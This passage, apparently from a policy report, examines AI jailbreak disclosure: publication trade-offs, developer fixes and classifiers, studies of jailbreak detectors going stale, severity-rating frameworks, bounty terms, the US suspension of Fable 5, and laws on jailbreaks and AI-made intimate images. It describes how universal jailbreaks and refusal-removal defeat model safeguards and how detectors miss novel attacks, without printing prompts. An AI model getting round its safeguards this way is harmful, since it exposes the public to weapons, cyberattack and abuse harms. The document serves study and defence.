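Supporters of open publication argue that attackers will discover techniques or trade them privately anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps users, independent researchers and sometimes developers from learning about a weakness. They also argue that publication would end the advantage of people who hoard new jailbreaks.

Critics can reply that a skilled group may find a technique without help, but many less determined people will use one only if it is easy to find and copy. In the Grok episode, attempts multiplied quickly once misuse became easy. A private report can usually alert the developer to a flaw without giving instructions to these less determined people.

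Supporters of restraint also point out that publication is practically irreversible, since deleted models are still available on the archive site. They worry most about severe harms. One successful attack with a biological weapon could do more damage than thousands of scams, so if a jailbreak gives real help with such a weapon, even a tiny rise in the chance of success might outweigh the benefits of publishing it.

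But keeping flaws private can also do harm. A developer may not fix a flaw that was reported privately, and anyone who already knows about it can keep using it. If researchers never publish evidence, the public has to rely on the developer's account of its safeguards. These are good reasons to disclose that a flaw exists and how serious it is, but weaker reasons to publish exact instructions.

Much of the disagreement over publishing jailbreaks is about whether people can already get the same help elsewhere. Someone who thinks that other models or a web search provide it will see little added risk in publication. Someone who thinks that the alternatives are less accurate or much harder to use will see more, even if both agree about how bad an attack would be. The availability of alternatives also varies by subject. There are many other ways to produce insults, but there may be very few other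 ways to get reliable expert help with a pathogen.

People disagree about whether publishing a jailbreak helps defenders more than attackers. Suppose 10 people a day misuse a secret jailbreak, and the developer would take 100 days to discover it without help, for a total of 1,000 misuses. If publication raises misuse to 200 a day but leads to a fix in three days, the total falls to 600. If the fix takes ten days, the total rises to 2,000. In this example, publication reduces misuse only if the developer fixes the flaw in less than five days. A private report that led to a fix in three days would limit the total to 30.

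Warnings about malicious skills are easier to justify because the attacker already has the skill, and a public warning lets users uninstall it and registries remove it. Publishing a way to remove an open model's refusals is much harder to defend on these grounds, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

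## How developers respond

When someone finds a jailbreak for a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can change the model or the safeguards around it. It first has to hear about the jailbreak and confirm that it works.

### From a report to a fix

When a researcher reports a prompt that gets a model to help break into computer networks, the developer's staff first check whether it is the kind of problem they handle. Anthropic, for example, doesn't try to prevent techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, because it sees no cybersecurity risk in them and publishes those prompts itself.

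Staff then try to reproduce the result. Kumari, drawing on Microsoft's research, points out that a prompt that fails once may succeed when someone repeats it. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a tester who gives up after ten attempts will miss it about 35% of the time. A report is much more useful if it gives the exact wording, the model version and the number of attempts. Staff also need to try the technique on other requests to find out whether it is a universal jailbreak.

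Next they grade its severity, which determines how urgently they act. According to Kumari, Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique alone. A prompt that is only a nuisance in a chatbot can be an emergency in an agent that can open a company's files.

The most thorough fix is to retrain the model to refuse. This protects the model even where no classifier is running, but it is slow and expensive. Piet, Chow and colleagues write in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (2025) that the safety training of models in use is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Retraining can also cause more over-refusal, and it may cover only the reported technique, as apparently happened with Claude v1.3 and role-play.

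A classifier is quicker to change because it is separate from the model. Developers can add new examples and retrain it within days. It will miss a request in a form it can't interpret. Some classifiers therefore also read the model's answer, which may be recognisably harmful even when the request was disguised. Anthropic reported that in an early test of such a system with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, or about 440 prompts. Kumari adds that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and can interrupt an answer or stop the model from using a tool.

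After a developer closes an account, anyone else who has the jailbreak prompt can still use it, and the banned user may be able to open another account. Bans are more useful against people who have to try many times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 at the higher rate would have a 69% chance of at least one success. Closing the account after three attempts would reduce this to 16%.

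After the fix, staff look for variants. Small changes to the wording got round the block that OpenAI apparently introduced in November 2023. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, and the Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks. Outsiders don't know how much the members use this arrangement.

Developers and researchers disagree about how much these repairs can achieve. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a programme for reporting them individually is the wrong solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since blocking one class doesn't prevent someone from finding another. In April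 2026, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Developers can't expect to eliminate jailbreaks, but that is a poor reason to ignore a report of one that works today.

### How quickly detectors go out of date

A classifier trained on older jailbreaks may not recognise newer ones. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, after a long clean-up. Many entries in that collection were sexual role-play stories that worked for only one purpose, while Piet and colleagues needed jailbreaks that people could combine with any harmful question.

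The researchers simulated the other 3,000. They recovered 188 archived copies of the JailbreakChat website, which showed how visitors' votes on 76 jailbreaks changed over time. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. Half the draws imitated beginners, who favour the jailbreaks with the most votes, and half imitated experienced users, who favour those gaining votes fastest. They then attached a different harmful question to each.

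Researchers trained a small language model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks, then ran it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% by the end.

No company could afford to have people label all the new requests each week, so Piet and colleagues had the detector label them and retrained it on its own labels. The table gives the share of jailbreaks each version caught over the whole period. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged.

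| Detector | Caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | Caught at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

A detector can improve by training on its own labels because popular jailbreaks change gradually. A new one usually resembles the old ones closely enough for the detector to label it correctly, and after training on it, the detector can recognise slightly more different ones the following week. If a new jailbreak looks nothing like the old ones, the detector will label it harmless and then learn to let it through.

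The method also needs a well-trained first version. When the researchers trained that version on one week of labelled data instead of a month, retraining it on its own labels gave slightly worse results than not retraining it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 97.5% with retraining and 98.0% without. To save money, they also tried retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about. This version caught 97.8%, again no better than the detector they never retrained.

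To detect unfamiliar jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests a prompt's effect, regardless of its appearance. If a model's answer seems harmful, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the user's question, combines it with each of ten other harmful questions, and sends each combination to a test model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak.

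On the 2023 data, this second system was less accurate than the retrained detector. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, with a 1% false-alarm rate. But it did much better on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were not in the data. It caught 51% of the successful attacks of one kind and 79% of the other, compared with 10% and 14% for the retrained detector. The researchers suggest using it to flag new techniques for human analysts, who could add them to the detector's training data.

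The 99.7% figure probably overstates how well the retrained detector works. Most of the jailbreaks in the test were copies of 76 texts with different questions attached, so after the first few copies the detector was often classifying a text that was already in its training data. That is realistic for people who paste popular prompts, but the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it, and they left out conversations in which a user escalates gradually. The study is good evidence that a detector needs regular retraining, but a poor guide to how a current one would perform against a determined expert.

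### The cost of false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A classifier that catches 99% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests will raise 990 true alarms and 99,990 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

If the company blocks every flagged request, it refuses about 100 harmless requests for each jailbreak it stops. If people check the alarms first, at one minute each, they will need 1,683 hours and will spend about 16 of them on real jailbreaks. Catching the last ten jailbreaks would hardly affect these numbers. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut the false alarms to 9,999, and about 9% of all alarms would then be real.

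Developers can also add a second stage. A fast classifier screens every request, and a slower, more careful one checks only those the first has flagged. Suppose the second stage is also right 99% of the time. Of the 100,980 requests the first stage flagged, it would flag 980 real jailbreaks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so roughly half of the remaining alarms would be real. The company has to run the slower check on only about 1% of its traffic, but the two stages together miss 20 jailbreaks, compared with 10 for the first stage alone.

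The real improvement would be smaller, because the two stages tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both classifiers may flag a nurse's question about a wound because of the same word. Stages that use different evidence, such as the request, the answer and the account's history, are less likely to be wrong about the same person. The system that Piet and colleagues built for unfamiliar jailbreaks also works in stages, running its ten test questions only after a check that takes less computing has flagged the model's answer.

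Detectors performed differently in published tests. PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, caught 86.9% of the jailbreaks in the 2023 data when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless requests. OpenAI's moderation service, which labels harmful text, had a false-alarm rate of 1.14% and was the most accurate of the six options Piet and colleagues considered for judging answers. These rates come from stored conversations and could be higher or lower on a live service with different users. The developer also chooses the threshold, as Anthropic did with its "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5.

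### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

Developers have mostly graded jailbreaks by their own rules, so a jailbreak that one company treats as an emergency might be routine at another. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released its Jailbreak Rating Framework, an attempt at a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

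Graders score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four factors. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious the jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely people are to find and use it. The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical.

The last column of the table scores a hypothetical technique that gets a model to help with one type of cyberattack. The help is clearly better than existing tools provide but falls short of what the model could do with no safeguards. The technique works on many targets, though only for that type of attack. Its user has to correct the model now and then, and somebody has posted it on a public forum. The scores are plausible, but another grader might choose differently for the first three.

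| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to a model without safeguards | 2 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from an expert | A beginner can run it with little effort | 2 |
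| Ease of discovery | Needs a great deal of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 3 |

The technique gets 3 out of 6 for seriousness and 5 out of 6 for likelihood. If the person who found it had told only the developer, and nobody else could have found it without months of costly work, the discovery score would be 0 and likelihood would fall to 2. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its rating even though the technique is the same.

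Capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can go. If a freely available model already gave the same help, the invented technique would score 0 for capability gain, and no amount of publicity could make it a serious jailbreak. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline. Attackers can already buy that service, so a jailbreak that helps them do it gives them no new capability. The developer should still address a flaw that scores 0, but ordinary policies and security practices are enough.

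The standard of comparison changes as public tools improve. In July, Anthropic gave the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same answer would score 0. A rating is therefore valid only for the date it was given, and developers may have to lower old ratings or explain why they no longer apply.

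That example comes from the Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft, which Anthropic worked on with other companies. The draft also has four factors, with nearly the same meanings, and grading stops if the capability gain is zero. Its five levels run from 0 to 4, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to fix, or if it is more dangerous when combined with another known flaw.

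Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but found no confirmation that one came from the other. A connection is very likely, because Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum and published its draft hoping it would become an agreed standard. Google and Microsoft, also founding members, contributed to the draft, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

The Forum's version is a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on the scale in the meantime.

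The company 0DIN runs a bounty programme that receives hundreds of submissions a month, which it grades with its own formula. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score rises with the share of companies and models affected, the range of subjects the technique works on, and the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers rated at 80% would score 6.95 out of 10. The formula doesn't consider whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. A technique that made every model repeat the contents of a public manual could score highly with 0DIN but get a zero for capability gain from the Forum. 0DIN's score helps compare how widely techniques work, but the Forum's is better for deciding what to fix first.

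Neither system ensures that the grader is impartial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers grade reports about their own models and have a reason to play down the findings, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. They want developers to publish their criteria in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

### Private reports, rewards and publication

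Someone who finds a jailbreak may have no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the reporting options in August 2026. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tested four leading models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of them, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. Both would benefit from better terms for researchers, but the terms they describe are specific enough for others to check.

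| Developer | How to report a jailbreak | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Acceptance into the programme and a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for the same risks | Acceptance and a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | No payment and no confidentiality agreement |
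| Google | Feedback button or legal form in the product | No place to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI | Email address for safety problems | No promise of a reply |

Meta, like Google and SpaceXAI, excludes jailbreaks from the programme through which it accepts reports of ordinary security flaws.

Reporting a technique privately keeps it away from people who would misuse it, but only helps if someone reads the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is a single case, and the company may handle other reports differently. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid replying for fear of lawsuits, because a written record that they knew about a danger could help someone who later sues them for negligence.

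Rewards give people a reason to look for flaws and report them to the developer. Anthropic has argued that without well-paid legitimate channels, people who find jailbreaks might sell them on the black market. However, its bounty programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without permission, even after the company has fixed them. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding, as well as all communication with the company. It is unclear whether a participant whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

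These terms put some people off. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were largely critical. One who was interested in this kind of testing said signing the agreement was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid.

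Many jailbreakers post their findings on X straight away, which brings them credit but lets every reader use the technique until the developer responds.

Security researchers have long followed a compromise in which they report a flaw privately, give the company a fixed period to repair it, usually a few months, and then publish. The deadline prevents the company from burying the finding. Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks comes close to this. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company, and they can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute these better terms to outside pressure, since Anthropic introduced them after the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5.

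The compromise does not fit jailbreaks perfectly. Once a software company fixes a particular hole, the details are fairly safe to publish, but a reworded jailbreak may work again or succeed on a competitor's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but may describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a deadline passes. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

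Researchers also risk punishment just for testing. Trying to get prohibited answers violates the developers' usage policies, whatever the tester's motive. Many companies offer security researchers a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who follow certain rules. This promise may not protect jailbreakers if the company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme. To be useful, it would also have to cover account bans, since a researcher who loses access can't check whether a fix works.

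A malicious user can claim to be a tester, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an independent clearinghouse that would verify the identity of people who submit reports. It would grade each jailbreak, alert all affected developers and governments at the same time, and set a deadline for publication. Participating developers would pay for the rewards. The clearinghouse would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

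### Techniques that developers adopt

Developers have no reason to block a technique that merely makes a model more useful, and they often build it in as a feature. ChatGPT now saves conversations, reasoning models work step by step without being asked, and coding agents accept repository files.

It is hard to prove that a company took any of these ideas from its users. Saving conversations is an obvious feature, and step-by-step prompting came from researchers. The default prompt with "Trending on artstation" is a clearer case of borrowing, because the phrase came from the community. The official version of a technique isn't always better than the prompt it replaces. OpenAI's JSON setting, for example, was less accurate than the prompt.

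Companies that test AI models also use jailbreakers' skills. Gray Swan has held 19 public contests in which people try to break models, and it uses the attacks they invent in its own tests. Contestants can show off a new technique there without posting it on a forum, and the testers get attacks that developers have not yet had a chance to block.

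## How governments respond and what the law covers

About a day after learning of a jailbreak in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that took Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable models, offline. Anthropic had launched it on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive security work. The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, rather than from an online community.

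### The suspension of Fable 5

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

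Anthropic received an order to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from both models. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The R Street Institute argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that such an order doesn't suit an online service, since users can disguise their location and an American can forward the answers to someone abroad.

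On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks itself and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. His earlier letter about Mythos 5 also mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

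Anthropic added a classifier trained to recognise the reported technique and left the model itself unchanged, The Tech Portal reports. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time in Anthropic's tests. That figure covers the technique as Amazon described it and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks reworded versions. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Even before the suspension, users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

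When the classifier blocks a request, the service sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. If those tests are right, the fix did little to limit what a user could learn from this technique. It also causes more false alarms for programmers.

### How serious the jailbreak was

In Amazon's report, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, the jailbreak added almost no risk. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that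 withdrawing models over such findings would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

The administration rejected this. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, argued that a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior official called the company's response "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Bracy's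 *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

The disagreement is partly about facts. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, while Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to that model. Since only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, officials had some reason to worry that safeguards that failed on a minor request might also fail on a dangerous one. But a jailbreak that works on one kind of request often fails on others, and testers had not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

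The most useful outside assessment comes from Katie Moussouris, the bounty expert who had criticised developers' confidentiality agreements. Anthropic gave her Amazon's report. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had made the kind of request people make when defending software, and that no developer could block it without making the model worse at that work. The extra false alarms in ordinary coding suggest she was at least partly right. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

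Nearly 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls. Their letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's report.

Government researchers may have reached a similar view. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary rather than a published finding.

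Anthropic has the better case on this jailbreak, because it named the models that could match the result and a qualified outsider agreed. Officials may have had other reasons to act. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

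Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than Fable 5 in FAR.AI's July test, so weak safeguards alone can't explain why the government singled out Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. Capability is a reasonable basis for a rule, since a jailbreak of a weaker model gives an attacker less. But the government had not published one, so developers could not know in advance how capable a model had to be, or how serious a jailbreak had to be, for officials to step in.

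### Whether the government had the authority

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The order covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

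Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from all countries. It also treated foreigners inside the United States as recipients of an export. The regulations allow this when someone "releases" controlled technology to them, but a person who chats with Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its parameters or code.

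The government could reply that someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this would probably not be enough. The regulations don't count giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. Lawfare is more favourable to the government and calls the legal framework "at least facially plausible". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

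In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick for the evidence. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether his department had followed the law's procedure for restricting a new technology. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI.

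An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to show the government advanced models before release, but participation was voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. One person familiar with the episode described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and public procedures.

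### Developers under EU law

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model, order its developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model if necessary. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

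The EU AI Act's most important duties for jailbreaks apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must try to break them through adversarial testing, reduce the serious risks they find, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. A "serious incident" involves actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak posted on a forum would usually not count until someone had used it to do damage. A developer who knew about the jailbreak would still have to consider the risk.

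Small open models fall well below the threshold. By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. The uncensored models that people most often publish are this size or smaller, so the developer of the original model usually had no legal duty to test how easily people could misuse it.

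### People who alter models, and hosts

Someone who alters a general-purpose model can become legally responsible as its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this generally happens only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so people who upload uncensored models will almost never reach that threshold.

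The guidelines work well for a hospital that retrains a model on medical notes, because the hospital would otherwise have to document a model it did not build. But they are based on the computing power used to change a model and do not account for the change's effect on safety. People who alter models may still break other laws, for example if they advertise a model for fraud or train it on illegal images.

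Websites that host models have limited liability in Europe and the United States. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that users upload unless it learns of the material and fails to act quickly. US law generally protects websites from civil claims over what their users post, with exceptions that include federal crimes and intellectual property. Courts have had little chance to decide how this protection applies to downloadable models. In both places, removing a model's refusals is not in itself a crime, and a host has to remove an uncensored model only if the model or the way it is presented is illegal.

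US lawmakers have begun to take an interest in these models. In late April 2026, members of the House attended a demonstration by a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Most of the models are on Hugging Face, where anyone can legally download them, but Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said after the demonstration that the material was readily available on "kind of the black market", according to WXXI News. Weidmann, who created a tool for removing refusals, told NPR that he was working to keep it available even if hosts took altered models down.

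### People who use or publish a technique

A person who uses a jailbreak to commit a crime is responsible for the crime. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a model wrote the emails, and people who use a model's code to break into a company's network break the same law as any other hacker. The harder legal question is whether getting past a model's refusal is illegal when no other offence follows.

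Bypassing an AI system's safeguards usually breaks the user's contract with the developer, and the normal penalty is a closed account. The developer could also sue, but it would have trouble proving a loss from one prohibited answer. The contract binds only people who have accepted its terms, so someone without an account who reposts a prompt has not broken it.

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what a person is allowed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had been paid to search a licence-plate database. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. A customer with a valid account who rewords a question to get around an AI system's rules seems to be in a similar position. The comparison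 is weaker if the prompt gets the system to reveal another customer's files, which the user had no right to see for any purpose.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works and supplying tools to do so. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. Researchers asked for one that would let them bypass the controls on AI models to study problems such as bias, but the Librarian refused in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' main difficulties, such as the risk of losing their accounts, came from the companies' rules, not Section 1201.

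This decision gave researchers less protection than they wanted but some reassurance, because it suggests that an ordinary jailbreak prompt may not legally count as breaking a digital lock. It is not a ruling that jailbreaking is lawful, and researchers would still need a promise of safe harbour from the developer.

British law comes closer to covering the person who publishes a technique. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to supply an "article", which includes electronic data, believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking or a related offence. A prompt that makes a model write attack code could plausibly be an article. The supplier does not have to want an attack to happen, which has long worried security researchers who share tools that both defenders and criminals use. The offence would not cover a jailbreak for sexual stories or political lobbying. Britain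 has no general law on advanced AI models comparable to the EU's, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers.

### AI-made intimate images

The law is much clearer about fake sexual images of real people. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers publishing such images, and England and Wales have separate offences for sharing, making and requesting them.

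| Law | What it prohibits or requires | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Marketing, deploying or using AI systems that make such material | December 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes | May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2026 |
| England and Wales | Sharing intimate images without consent, including fakes | January 2024 |
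| England and Wales | Making fake intimate images of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to | February 2026 |

Suppose a man uses an uncensored model to make a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his computer. He has committed an offence in England, but not under the US Take It Down Act, because he hasn't published the image, though some states have stricter laws. The people on the 4chan board who posted photographs of women and asked others to make nude versions of them would commit an offence in England just by asking.

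The European ban mainly targets the businesses behind the technology. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes its wording, which covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such systems. The Act's rules for users generally exclude people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so national criminal law will probably apply instead to a private individual who makes an image at home. EU countries have until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publish such fakes where this is likely to cause serious harm.

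General image models are still legal. Their providers need adequate technical safeguards against this use, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Many cases will depend on what counts as adequate. If a user gets past good safeguards with a new jailbreak, the provider may have complied with the law even though its model made an illegal image. The provider would be in a weaker position if the jailbreak had been on a public forum for months, because it could no longer easily claim that it had no way of knowing. Publishing a technique could therefore affect a provider's liability.

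The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading.

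Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the ban should "at least force large companies to think more about protective measures". The largest known case involved one such company, whose Grok service generated millions of images that it could have refused to make. The ban will have less effect on forums whose members run open models at home or download them from an archive outside the EU. It may also be unclear whether a model file counts as an "AI system" without the software needed to run it.

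None of these laws specifically covers posting a prompt for getting past an image generator's safeguards. Prosecutors would have to show that the person who posted it had helped or encouraged someone else's offence. That is realistic in a Telegram group whose members discuss which women to target, but much harder when someone posts a general technique and knows nothing about the readers.

### Whether to ban the publication of prompts

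A law against publishing jailbreaks would close that gap, but in the United States it would raise a First Amendment objection. A prompt is text, and the amendment protects most text, including much that is dangerous. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A prompt on Reddit that readers might use next month doesn't meet that standard.

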